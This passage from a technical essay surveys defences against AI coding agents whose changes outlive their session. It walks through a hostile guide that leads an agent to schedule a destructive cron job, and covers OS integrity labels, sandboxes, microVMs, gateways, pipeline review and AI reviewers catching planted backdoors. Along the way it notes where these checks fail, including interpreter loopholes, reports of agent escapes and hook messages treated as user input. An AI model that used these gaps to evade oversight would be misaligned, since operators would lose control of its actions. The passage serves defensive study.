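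Some existing tests come closer to this case than the three Hempel and colleagues used. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) has 60 tasks about harm that persists in stored state. Some restart the agent between planting an instruction and checking its effect, and others schedule a recurring job that copies files out after the session ends. Running Kairos on these tasks would show how well the oracle judges a change whose effects it has not observed.

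For now, it is probably safest to make Alice the oracle for such a job. When the agent finishes, Kairos could show her that the job came from Eve's guide and that nothing has run it yet, which is more than an ordinary approval prompt would show. The operator could also forbid all changes to the schedule file, but would then have to add legitimate jobs by hand. Neither measure checks what the script does on 1 April. That would require a monitor on the machine that runs it.

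## Operating systems that check a program's origin before running it

The kernel on Alice's machine will still be running on 1 April, and no scheduler can start a program without it. The kernel could therefore decide then whether to allow the clean-up job, if it had a record that an agent wrote the script after reading Eve's guide. An ordinary kernel has no such record. Kubernetes also decides whether to allow a job when it starts, but it uses the job's namespace rather than its author. Several operating systems do take a file's origin into account, and either record it in a label or infer it from something else, such as the folder.

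### The low-water-mark rule

Kenneth Biba, of the MITRE Corporation, proposed a rule of this kind in the 1970s. Military computer systems already labelled information by secrecy, to stop it from leaking. Biba labelled files and processes by integrity, roughly how far people can trust them not to be corrupt. Under his low-water-mark policy, a process p has an integrity level i(p), a file f has a level i(f), and three rules apply:

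- **Read:** i(p) becomes min(i(p), i(f)).
- **Write:** p may write to f only if i(f) ≤ i(p).
- **Start a program:** if p starts the program in f, the new process gets the level min(i(p), i(f)).

Biba also described a stricter policy, under which a high process may not read low files. An agent working at the high level could never open Eve's guide. The low-water-mark policy lets the agent read the guide but then removes some of the agent's permissions.

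Suppose there are two levels, and that Eve's guide and the project folder are low while Alice's tax records and the system's settings are high.

| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | The agent, which starts high, reads Eve's guide | The agent drops to low |
| 10 March | The agent tries to change a system setting | The kernel refuses, because the setting is high |
| 10 March | The agent writes the clean-up script in the project | The kernel allows the write, and the script is low |
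| 1 April | The scheduler, which is high, starts the script | The new process is low |
| 1 April | The script deletes old files in the project | The kernel allows it |
| 1 April | The script tries to delete Alice's tax records | The kernel refuses, because the records are high |

The script's label still held the necessary information at the last refusal, three weeks after the agent's session ended. Tether has similar labels, but only Tether applies them, whereas a kernel rule also covers processes that the scheduler starts.

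The rule has gaps. It restricts changes but not reading, so the low script could still read Alice's private key and upload it. It also would not have helped with the original cleaning job if the agent had read nothing low before making its mistake, because the faulty script would have been high. An operator can make such scripts low by starting every agent low. FreeBSD's *mac lomac.4* (2012) describes a label on a program file that makes the program start at a lower level, but the program can later raise its level, which an operator would not want an agent to do.

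Alice's scheduler reads its schedule from the project folder, which is low, so under the first rule the scheduler drops to low, and so does every job it starts afterwards. A designer could prevent this by having a separate process read each schedule and start its jobs.

### LOMAC

Fraser's *LOMAC* (2001) put the low-water-mark rule into a module for standard Linux kernels. Researchers had built similar protections for 25 years, but few people used them. Fraser thought this was probably because they broke existing software, gave administrators more work and disrupted people's habits, so he designed LOMAC to need no configuration.

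LOMAC has two levels, high for system programs, libraries and configuration files, and low for users' files, downloads and programs that use the network. It sets a file's level from its path using 25 built-in rules. If several rules match, the one with the longest path applies. When a process makes a system call, LOMAC compares the levels, passes the call to the kernel if they permit it, and then lowers the process's level if necessary. Early versions checked one copy of a file's path and let the kernel fetch the path again, so a program could change the path in between. Fraser fixed this by giving the kernel the copy that LOMAC had checked.

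The levels apply even to root, so the April job could not replace a system program if it ran as root at the low level. LOMAC would not have protected the tax records, though, because everything in a user's home folder has the low level. According to *mac lomac.4*, FreeBSD's version can protect a user's data if somebody gives the data a higher level than the attacker's, but that person has to choose which files to raise.

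### SELinux and the label on a cron table

SELinux labels files and processes too, but its labels are not ranked from low to high. Each process belongs to a domain, and a policy lists what each domain may do. A process can enter a new domain when it executes a program, which SELinux calls a domain transition. The policy has to permit the transition and list the program file's label as an entry point to the new domain. A process can't enter that domain by executing a file without such a label, whatever the file's path.

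Cron's tables need a separate check because cron reads them as configuration and never executes them. In a reply to Mark Westerman on the SELinux mailing list (*Cron*, 2001), the developer Stephen Smalley explained that SELinux's version of cron treats a table as if it were an executable script. Cron works out the domain for the user's job, then checks whether the table's label is an entry point to that domain. Without this check, a root process in an unprivileged domain could plant a table for a privileged user.

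A cron table's label depends on its folder and on the process that created it. In *RHEL5 + strict policy*, Adamowski (2007) reports editing a web server's cron table as root. The table got an administrator's label, which was not an entry point for the web server's jobs, so the check failed. His system was in permissive mode, in which cron logs the failure but still runs the job. In enforcing mode, cron refuses the job.

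This check can distinguish an agent from its user only if the agent runs in its own domain. If they share a domain, their cron tables get the same label. The check also covers only the table, not the scripts listed in it. openSUSE's *cronjob_selinux* lists two file labels as entry points for the cron job domain, one for users' tables and one for shells. Once cron starts a shell in that domain, the shell can read any script the domain is allowed to read. If an agent changed thirty days to three in the cleaning script, the table's label would stay the same and the job would still run.

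Exceptions can weaken the check further. In Red Hat Bugzilla (2015), a tester reported that cron was refusing system jobs whose crontab files had network file system labels. ManKier's *system_cronjob_selinux* now lists those labels as entry points for system jobs. SELinux usually gives every file on such a file system the same label, so the label no longer shows who wrote the crontab.

### Android's writable folders

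Android 10 uses a file's location, rather than a record of its author, to determine whether an app can run it. An app can write to its own home folder, so any program there may be one that the app wrote or downloaded. According to Android Developers' *Behavior changes*, an ordinary app that targets Android 10 cannot directly call execve(), the system call that starts a program from a file, on anything in that folder. Apps should load compiled code only from the package that the user installed.

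The rule uses no labels that someone would have to maintain or could forge, and the app's purpose makes no difference. But it treats a compiler's correct output the same as a malicious download, and it doesn't apply to apps that target older versions of Android.

### Quarantine marks on macOS

macOS puts a quarantine mark on many files that come from outside, such as downloads. When somebody opens a marked program, or an app loads a marked library, a component called Gatekeeper checks whether an identified developer signed it and whether Apple has scanned it. If not, macOS warns the user or blocks the file.

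Apps in Apple's App Sandbox also mark the files they write with a quarantine attribute. In *macOS 14.5 marks files opened in non-notarized apps with quarantine attribute*, a discussion on Apple's developer forum, a programmer suggested that the marks stop a sandboxed app from writing a script and having another program run it without the user's permission. An Apple engineer agreed, and added that quarantine generally ignores documents but checks file types that can contain code. On his Mac, a marked text file opened normally, but a marked Markdown file did not, because Markdown can contain HTML.

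This comes close to what the style checker in the editor example needed, because other programs can see from the mark that the file came from a sandboxed program. In *App Sandbox and the loading of libraries written at runtime*, another developer explains that a library loaded by a sandboxed app stays in the sandbox, but a separate program that the app writes and opens without a mark would run outside it. However, the marks come from Apple's App Sandbox, and the developer's libraries caused no warning when he turned it off. By default, a command-line agent that doesn't use the App Sandbox leaves no marks on the files it writes.

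### Signatures on Linux files

Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can check a file's content before a process uses the file, a step called appraisal. The IMA documentation's *Policy Syntax* describes rules an administrator can set to apply when a program is about to start, when a process maps a library into memory, or when a process opens a file. IMA checks a program late enough that nothing can modify the file between the check and the start. If a check fails, enforce mode blocks the operation, while log mode only records the failure.

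IMA compares a file's content with a hash or a signature, and only the signature is evidence of origin. According to *IMA and EVM Concepts* in the IMA documentation, IMA stores a new hash when a program finishes changing a file, if the policy covers writes. If an agent edited a file, the new hash would therefore match and the file would pass the next check.

Signing a file requires a private key, which the documentation recommends keeping off the machine. If an agent changed thirty days to three in a signed script, the signature would no longer match, and IMA could block the script from running at 02:00. But IMA does not check file names, so anybody able to rename files could replace one signed program with another, and the replacement would still pass.

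### Scripts that reach the kernel as data

Whether IMA refuses the edited script depends on how cron starts it. If the cron table names the script itself, the kernel executes the script and a rule about starting programs applies. If the table names Python and lists the script as an argument, the kernel executes Python, a signed program that came with the operating system. Python then opens the script as it would any data file, so the rule doesn't apply to the script. Android's ban on execve() and SELinux's entry points have the same weakness.

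An IMA rule about opening files would cover the script but also the spreadsheet, so every file the job reads might need a signature. The low-water-mark rule avoids this problem by lowering Python's integrity level as soon as Python reads a low-integrity script.

Since version 6.14, Linux has had a way for an interpreter to tell the kernel which files it is about to treat as code. The Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* describes the steps:

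1. The interpreter opens the script.
2. It passes the open file to the kernel and asks whether the kernel would allow somebody to execute it. Passing the open file and not its path prevents a swap between the check and the use.
3. The kernel applies its rules for execution and returns an answer, without running anything.
4. The interpreter reads two settings on its own process to find out whether it must obey the answer.

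One setting restricts script files, and the other restricts commands that a user types or passes to the interpreter as text.

| Restrict files | Restrict direct commands | What the interpreter should run |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Everything (the default) |
| On | Off | Files that pass the check, and any direct command |
| Off | On | Any script file, but no direct commands |
| On | On | Only files that pass the check |

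By default, the interpreter ignores the answer, but administrators can log it to find out what a stricter setting would break. A login manager, a service manager, a container runtime or a sandboxing tool can turn the settings on and lock them.

Cron works badly with the stricter setting. It passes the command in each table entry to a shell as text, so a shell that refused direct commands would refuse every cron job. Restricting only files would let the shell start the job, and Python would then refuse to run an unapproved script. A harmful command written directly in the table would still run, so SELinux's check on the table would remain useful.

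The kernel's check is only as reliable as the rules it applies. Users can normally mark their own files as executable, and so can an agent that shares their account. According to the documentation, only trusted code should therefore be executable, which requires a way to protect the code's integrity, such as IMA's signatures. Security modules can also control or log the requests, according to the Linux kernel's history log.

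The check also depends on the interpreter requesting it. An older version of Python runs the script without doing so, and a build tool may not treat its project files as code. By Anderson's reasoning, every interpreter on the machine becomes part of the security apparatus. The administrator has some control over this, because an interpreter is itself a program that the kernel starts. A machine that ran only signed programs could leave out interpreters that don't request the check. That would be practical on a server with a few fixed jobs, but much less so on a programmer's laptop.

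### Labels that spread

Under the low-water-mark rule, a process that starts at level i₀ and reads n files ends up at the level

min(i₀, i(f₁), …, i(fₙ))

so one low file is enough to lower it, and reading more high files never raises it again. In *LWM*, a mailing-list post, Fraser explained that low data lowers a process in LOMAC even if it arrives through a pipe, a connection that passes one program's output to another. Programmers use pipes constantly. A terminal session that reads the output of one low program would become low, along with everything the user started from it later. LOMAC cannot tell whether the low data did any harm, so it treats a corrupted process and a healthy one alike.

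macOS marks have spread in practice. The Eclectic Light Company's *Quarantine* (2019) reports that most of the marked items on a Mac are documents and not apps, and that in most cases macOS has no record of why. In July 2026 a user, Anton, in *Marked seems to quarantine files automatically on my system*, complained that a sandboxed viewer had marked a plain local document that he had only opened. A mark like that records contact with an app and not authorship, so a check that relied on it would often suspect the wrong program.

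Labels are a particular problem for coding agents, whose job is to produce files that will run. Termux, which gives Android users a Linux command line, could not adopt Android 10's rule and stayed on the older target level. Google Play requires the newer level, so Termux stopped receiving updates there. A coding agent that compiled a program in its own folder and then ran it as a test would break the same rule.

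The developer in the App Sandbox discussion had a similar problem with a game launcher he maintains. The game's add-ons unpack a library, load it and later delete it. In the sandbox, Gatekeeper blocked the library, and the game usually crashed. By the time the user reached the settings page to approve the library, the add-on had deleted it. Apple offers a permission that lets an app write programs without a quarantine mark. An Apple engineer says in *How to remove quarantine flags for files downloaded by sandboxed app* that it is meant for apps that generate code locally, such as programming environments. A coding agent fits that description, but giving it the permission would remove the marks from the files that somebody wanted to check.

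IMA's documentation suggests keeping unsigned files that are still in testing on a separate file system that IMA doesn't appraise. This is sensible for a programmer, because it keeps the workspace usable and the operating system protected. But it also means IMA doesn't check any script in the workspace, including any that cron is scheduled to run.

Biba's rule suits programming better than an outright ban, because a low-integrity program can still run. An agent's tests would work as long as they wrote only to low-integrity files. But if a program the agent wrote has legitimate work at the high-integrity level, such as installing an update, someone has to review it and raise its label first.

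### Who can approve a file

The low-water-mark rule makes raising a label awkward. To copy a reviewed script into a high folder, a process has to read the script, which drops the process to low and stops it from writing in that folder. Some program therefore needs an exemption from the rule, and that program must be as hard to tamper with as the monitor.

A low-integrity agent can't alter the script once the script is labeled high-integrity. The edit from thirty days to three would fail, and the agent would have to submit a new version for review. An SELinux label doesn't prevent the edit by itself, because the label normally stays on the file when the content changes. The policy also has to block the agent's domain from writing to files with that label.

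The systems give the power of approval to different people:

| System | Who can let a refused file run |
|---|---|
| LOMAC | Whoever writes the path rules before compiling the module |
| SELinux | An administrator, by changing the file's label or the policy |
| Android 10 | The app's developer, by putting the code in the installed package |
| macOS quarantine | The user, in System Settings, or a program that can remove the mark |
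| IMA with signatures | Anyone with a private key that the machine accepts |
| Linux script check | Whoever controls the kernel's rules for executing files |

Administrators sometimes approve a cron table without reviewing it. Adamowski fixed his web server's job by resetting the table's label to the default for its folder, which required no decision about the content. In *Bug 1052401* (Mailhot, 2014), cron refused a user's own table, and the policy's maintainer recommended turning on a setting that allows such jobs in general. Both repairs were reasonable because the people concerned had written the tables themselves. On a machine with an agent, an administrator with the same habits would approve the agent's tables as well.

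The agent must also be unable to approve its own files. On macOS, this depends on whether the agent runs in a sandbox. The developer who asked about quarantine flags found that his code could remove a flag in an app without a sandbox but not in a sandboxed one. Permission to write programs without the flag is harder to obtain at run time, because the developer's build puts it in the app's code signature, as Apple's *Enabling App Sandbox* explains.

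IMA offers the firmest separation if the private key is on another machine. An agent with root access on Alice's computer still couldn't sign a script. It also couldn't easily get the kernel to accept a new key of its own, because the new key must be signed with a key the kernel already trusts, or the machine's owner must confirm it in a menu at startup. The policy needs protection too, and an administrator can require any new policy to be signed.

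For Alice, that would mean copying each new version of the April script to the other machine, reading it there and signing it. She might accept this for one monthly job, but probably not for every test the agent writes. Like an approved hash, her signature would guarantee the script's text but not its effects on 1 April.

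## Containers, disposable machines and the changes that leave them

Alice has to sign each script because her computer keeps whatever the agent leaves on it. She could instead let the agent work in a separate environment and delete it when the task ends, so nothing the agent scheduled there could run afterwards. But she wants to keep some of the agent's work, and whatever leaves the environment can still run elsewhere later.

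### What each layer isolates

A Linux container is a group of ordinary processes to which the kernel applies extra limits. Namespaces give the processes their own view of the file system, the network and the other running programs. Control groups limit how much memory and processor time they use. Containers usually add seccomp, a filter that can block one kind of system call altogether. Seccomp can't read the file path that a program passes to the kernel, so it can't allow writes in one folder and block them in another. Landlock, another kernel feature, can apply different rules to different folders.

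A container shares the host computer's kernel. gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host's kernel. A microVM runs its own complete kernel on virtual hardware.

| Layer | What it limits | What a child process inherits | What must work correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namespaces and control groups | What processes can see and how much they can use | Its parent's namespaces and control group | The host's kernel and the program that sets up the container |
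| Seccomp and Landlock | Which system calls and files a process may use | Its parent's restrictions, which it can tighten but not loosen | The host's kernel |
| gVisor | Which requests reach the host's kernel | The same substitute kernel | gVisor and the parts of the host's kernel it still uses |
| MicroVM | All access to the host | The boundary, which surrounds every process in the machine | The hypervisor and the program that supplies the virtual hardware |

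A job that the host's cron starts escapes the limits that processes inherit, but a virtual machine's boundary doesn't depend on which process started which. If a virtual machine or container has its own cron, a job scheduled there runs inside the same boundary as the agent.

Products often combine these layers. Nvidia's OpenShell, a program for running agents, uses seccomp to catch every attempt to open a network connection and passes each one to a supervisor, which applies the user's policy. It uses Landlock to limit which files the agent can access.

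*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) explains that a hostile agent in a microVM would have to break through the program that supplies the virtual hardware before it could reach the host. That is harder than attacking a shared kernel, but possible. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents have escaped from both containers and virtual machines through bugs and misconfigurations. The Airlock system moves OpenShell's supervisor into a second virtual machine and uses the processor's security features to separate the two machines from each other and from the host. An agent that takes over its own machine's kernel still has to send every file and network request through the supervisor. In tests on a development board, this design slowed file operations and short network messages by less than 15 per cent but cut network bandwidth by half or more.

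Strong isolation can also be too slow or inconvenient for small jobs. According to *Sandlock* (2026), the overhead of setting up a container or microVM can be out of proportion to a Python script that runs for 50 milliseconds, and gVisor can cause compatibility problems for build tools. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40 per cent of 68 coding-agent users ran their agents in any kind of sandbox.

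### A machine deleted at 14:02

Suppose the agent in the scheduling example works in a microVM. At 14:00 it writes the cleaning script, at 14:01 it schedules the script with the microVM's own cron, and at 14:02 the user deletes the microVM. This also deletes the script, the cron table and cron itself, so the script doesn't run at 02:00 and the tax records are safe.

Deleting the microVM also removes Git hooks, altered settings, false notes and forged transcripts, as long as they are on its own disk. This avoids the weakness of the lists that block writes to cron's folders, which is that someone has to list the places where a scheduler or an editor might look. GitHub runs Copilot's cloud agent in a temporary environment of this kind, behind a firewall.

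The user loses the nightly cleaning too, however. To get it, they have to copy the script to the real computer and schedule it there, which brings back the original problem. More generally, deletion has no effect on anything that left the machine before 14:02:

- Files in a mounted folder, which is a folder on the user's computer that the microVM can also use. SideKernel aims to protect only the parts of the disk that the user doesn't mount. If the agent writes to a mounted project, the user's editor can still run its style checker.
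- Commits that the agent pushed to a shared repository, from which other people and machines download code.
- Packages that the agent published, which strangers may already have installed.
- Cloud resources, such as a server or a Kubernetes CronJob that the agent created in somebody else's data centre.
- Credentials that the agent copied into a log, a message or another computer, which work until they expire or somebody revokes them.

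Users can avoid the first of these by giving the microVM a copy of the project and reviewing the changes before bringing them back. Preventing the others usually requires control over the network, because they leave through a connection, not the disk.

### Local services with more rights than the agent

An agent that builds software may need to start containers, for example to run a test database. On many computers it would do this through the container daemon, a background program that creates containers and often runs as root. Some legitimate containers need access to the host, so the daemon must be able to grant it. A program that can send the daemon any request therefore effectively has the daemon's rights.

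As with systemd-run, a container that the daemon starts doesn't inherit the limits on the agent's own container. If the agent can use the daemon freely, the daemon is another example of Hardy's confused deputy and becomes part of the trusted base, the set of components that must work correctly for the protection to hold.

One fix is to keep the agent away from the daemon and give it a narrower service. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes this design for Agentic Workflows, a product that runs agents on GitHub's build machines. Only a trusted gateway can contact the daemon, which it uses to start the tool servers specified in the workflow's configuration. The agent can use those tools but can't request a container with its own settings. GitHub lists the gateway among the components whose failure could undermine everything else, along with the firewall, the container software, the kernel,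 the hypervisor and the hardware. Another fix is to run a separate daemon inside the agent's microVM, so that even root access is confined to that microVM.

In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker recommends the same structure for agents in the cloud, a closed environment with a gateway as its only opening. He adds that the tools behind the gateway must also be safe against misuse by the agent. If the gateway forwarded every request to an all-powerful daemon, the agent could do anything the daemon can, even with only one opening.

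### A commit on its way to production

Suppose an agent's microVM has one such opening, which lets the agent push commits to a team's repository. Alice asks the agent to speed up the builds of an online shop. The agent writes a script that clears old files from a cache before each build, and pushes the change at 14:00. Alice deletes the microVM at 14:02.

Her colleague Bob reads the change and approves it at 15:30. At 15:40 a build machine downloads the approved code, runs the script, builds the shop and installs the new version. The build machine has deployment credentials, which let it change anything on the shop's servers. In the microVM, the cache setting named an empty folder, but on the build machine it names a shared store that also holds earlier versions of the shop, and the script deletes them. When the new version fails that evening, the team has no earlier version to restore.

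The build machine is like cron, except that Bob's approval, rather than the clock, starts the job. Deleting the microVM made no difference, because the script was already outside it.

A team can reduce the risk before Bob opens the change. Build services often test a change as soon as it arrives, so they run code nobody has reviewed. GitHub treats Copilot's agent like an outside contributor, so workflows (GitHub's name for automated pipelines) don't run on the agent's changes until a person approves the run. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that workflows may have access to secrets, but that waiting for approval slows feedback. Administrators can therefore turn off the approval requirement.

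A better compromise is to test unreviewed changes immediately on a machine with no secrets. In the shop's case, a test build without credentials would probably have failed when the script tried to clear the shared store, and Bob would have seen the error before approving.

#### Separate approval for pipeline files

The files that define a build pipeline are usually in the same repository as the code. A change to one of them can expose credentials to a new program, or remove the tests that would have checked the rest of the change. Agents don't edit these files often. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) found that they made up about 1.1 per cent of the file changes it studied. Developers were only slightly stricter with agents' proposals that included a pipeline file, merging 67.8 per cent of them compared with 71.8 per cent of the others. Builds succeeded about equally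 often in both groups, but this is weak evidence of safety, because the shop's build succeeded too.

Many of these changes get little scrutiny. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) studied merged changes from June and July 2025. Among agents' changes that mixed application code with deployment files, 43 to 56 per cent merged without outside review, typically in under 31 minutes. These figures can't show whether the developer who ran the agent read its work privately. Soualhi and Suleiman call for access controls based on file paths, so that particular people have to approve any change to a pipeline file.

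Such a rule would not have helped the shop, because the pipeline file already ran the project's build scripts and didn't change. The team could instead divide the pipeline into two jobs. The first runs the project's scripts without deployment credentials and produces a finished package. The second has the credentials but installs the package using only commands from the protected pipeline file. The faulty script would run in the first job, where it could not delete the earlier versions. The shop would still have access to its customer database when it runs, so a harmful change to the shop's code could still do damage.

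#### Protected branches and signed provenance

The second job should accept code only from a protected branch, a line of development that changes can join only after meeting set conditions. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* states that the agent can push only to its own branches, and that the person who requested a change can't approve it. Because of this rule, the work of Alice's agent went to Bob for approval. The highest level in SLSA's *Source*, part of a specification for protecting software on its way to users, requires two trusted people to review every change to a protected branch.

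Bob approves source code, but the servers run a package made from it. Signed provenance connects the two by recording which source and build process produced the package, with a signature that others can check. SLSA's *Build* defines three levels. At level 1, the record exists but is easy to forge. At level 2, a hosted build service signs it, so nobody can alter the package afterwards without detection.

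Level 3 adds two protections against the build scripts themselves. The service must keep its signing key from them, because a script with the key could forge the record. It must also prevent one build from influencing another, since a build of unreviewed code could otherwise leave a file in a shared cache for a later build with credentials to use.

A server can check provenance as an admission check when somebody tries to install a package. It would refuse a package that someone had built on a laptop from unreviewed code. The check might also have exposed part of the 2024 backdoor in xz Utils, a widely used compression tool, because the attacker relied on a build script that was in the released files but not in the repository (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *CyberDual*). The shop's script, however, came from approved source code through the official pipeline, so its provenance would be valid.

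### YUL and the code a project downloads

Pipeline files often refer to ready-made steps that other people maintain, and projects list the libraries they need in files called manifests. A build may download and run all of these, so Bob's approval also depends on code that isn't in the change. *YUL* adds a hook to the coding agent that looks up each package in its public registry when the agent tries to write a manifest or run an installation command. The hook blocks the action if a package doesn't exist or if its declaration rules out the latest version. In the second case, the hook's message names the latest release.

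The researchers wrote 60 tasks covering five package systems and GitHub's workflows. No task mentioned a dependency, so the agents had to choose dependencies themselves. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash attempted each task three times with YUL and three times without it, for 720 runs in all. The table covers runs in which the agent declared the expected dependency.

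| | Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated version, without YUL | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |
| Outdated version corrected, with YUL | 39 of 42 (93%) | 52 of 54 (96%) |

The results for workflow files matter most for build pipelines. Without YUL, both agents wrote an outdated version in all 30 of their runs because they recalled it from training instead of looking it up. They also used a tag such as "v4", which the publisher can move to different content, as with a container image's tag. YUL suggests the exact commit instead, so the content can't change, and the agent used that commit in every corrected run.

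The remaining failures had different causes. YUL did not read one unusual part of a manifest format, and Opus once kept an older version for compatibility. DeepSeek sometimes treated YUL's message as a possible hostile instruction because the message mentioned releases newer than the model's training data. In two runs, DeepSeek never accepted the correction. Opus did not show this behavior, probably because Claude Code instructs the model to treat messages from hooks as coming from the user. That instruction makes the messages more effective, but it also lets anyone who can edit a hook send messages that the model treats as the user's.

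YUL checks a dependency's version, not its behaviour. The latest release usually has the latest security fixes, but it may also be malicious in ways nobody has noticed yet. YUL also can't cover manifests written as programs. In one run, DeepSeek built its list of dependencies with Python code, which YUL could not interpret without running it. YUL's check on what the agent requests is also separate from signed provenance, which records what a build service produced.

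### Credentials that end with the task

Isolation and review offer little protection once an agent has copied a credential elsewhere, so the simplest defence is not to give the agent one. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that in Agentic Workflows, a proxy outside the agent's container adds the key for the model's provider, while the gateway holds the keys for tools. The agent can therefore use these services without having a key to copy.

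Where an agent does need access of its own, the credential can expire when the task ends. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, describes such a design for Cloudflare, a company that runs network and security services. A broker issues a credential that identifies the agent, the person it acts for and the task. The credential works only together with a second key, which the harness holds and the model never receives, so a copy of the credential alone is useless. The most it can permit is

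C = T ∩ H ∩ A ∩ R

where T is what an approved template allows for this kind of task, H is the person's own authority, A is the agent service's authority, and R is what the owner of the resource permits. During the task, C can shrink but never grow. If the agent reads protected data, for example, the system first removes its access to outside destinations and only then releases the data.

Silverlock's main example is an agent that compares financial records every night. Each run counts as a new task and gets a new credential, which lasts ten minutes in this example. This suits scheduled work well because it applies current rules every night instead of relying on a decision from months ago. A file-cleanup agent could get permission to delete files in one folder and would lose it when the night's run ended.

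The agent's credential has expired by 15:40, but the cache script can still run because the build machine runs it with its own credentials. Silverlock acknowledges that the design can't prevent leaks along a path outside its checks. To cover the pipeline, the team would have to limit the build machine's credentials too, for instance by letting a deployment install a new version but not delete old ones. In March, GitHub (2026) announced plans for more narrowly scoped credentials in its pipelines, workflow policies and limits on network access.

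### Can anyone review the change at the exit?

Making all of an agent's work leave through one place arguably only moves the problem, because Bob still has to decide whether the work is safe. To do that, he has to judge what a program will do, and by Rice's theorem no procedure can answer that correctly for every program.

Some exits are easier to check because what passes through them is simple. Brooker's example is a rule that a refund may not exceed the purchase price. A gateway can enforce this rule exactly by comparing two numbers, whatever the agent's reasoning. A commit is harder to check because it contains code for another machine to run.

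Even so, a single exit makes the review easier. The team has only one place to protect and can check that nothing gets around it. The reviewer has more time, because the agent has finished and no command is waiting for approval. The reviewer also sees all the changes together, including combinations whose parts look harmless separately, such as a script and the schedule that starts it. If Bob can't tell what a script does, he can refuse it and ask for a simpler one, which takes little effort when an agent does the rewriting.

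Recent studies tested how well such reviews work. Yang and colleagues had AI agents plant 1,088 exploitable security flaws in changes to 14 widely used libraries, then asked three AI reviewers to find and repair them. Yang's team judged each review by running the exploit on the code the reviewer left. *PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) tested six combinations of reviewing tool and model on 208 attacks, each made up of several changes. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) tested Lily, a tool that looks for backdoors by running a program on many automatically generated inputs. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed developers working with AI coding assistants.

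| Study | Form of review | Harmful code found |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Three AI reviewers, all attacks | 85–91% |
| Yang and colleagues | One AI reviewer, only the altered commits and those that depend on them | 90% |
| Yang and colleagues | The same reviewer and attacks, with the full recent history | 80% |
| Wang and colleagues | AI reviewers, one proposed change at a time | 50–60% |
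| Wang and colleagues | AI reviewers, a long series of changes at once | 16–22% |
| *Not In My Git Yard* | Running each commit | 90% of runs |
| *Not In My Git Yard* | Running each release | 83% of runs |
| *From Preventive to Reactive* | Developers in coding sessions | 2 of 14 developers |

The studies used different flaws and different definitions of success, so rows can be compared only within a study. All the rates concern harmful code, so they don't show how often a reviewer would reject good work. The evidence about people is especially weak because the 14 developers were working on tasks, not guarding a repository.

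The two within-study comparisons weaken part of the case for a single exit, because reviewers did worse when they received more material at once, even though it contained everything they needed. A complete change set is therefore useful only if it is small. Bob should get the agent's own changes and the code that depends on them, without a month of unrelated work. GitHub's Agentic Workflows help by holding the agent's proposals until it finishes and limiting how many it can submit.

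A second reviewer helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Yang and colleagues found that a model from another company caught about two thirds of the flaws that a Claude reviewer had missed. For Sonnet 5, the weakest of the three reviewers, that would reduce the share of attacks that survived from about 14 to about 5 per cent. GitHub's exit check includes a review by an AI agent, but by default the reviewing agent uses the same AI engine as the agent that did the work. The finding suggests that a different engine would be a better choice.

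Extra time may matter less than it seems. Lily found slightly more backdoors when it ran for up to an hour, but most of the benefit came sooner. However long Bob spent, he could have learned what the cache setting contained on the build machine only by looking there or testing the script under the same conditions. The team should therefore assume that some harmful changes will pass review, and should limit the rights of whatever runs them. If Bob misses the fault in the cache script, a build job without deployment credentials still can't delete the earlier versions of the shop.
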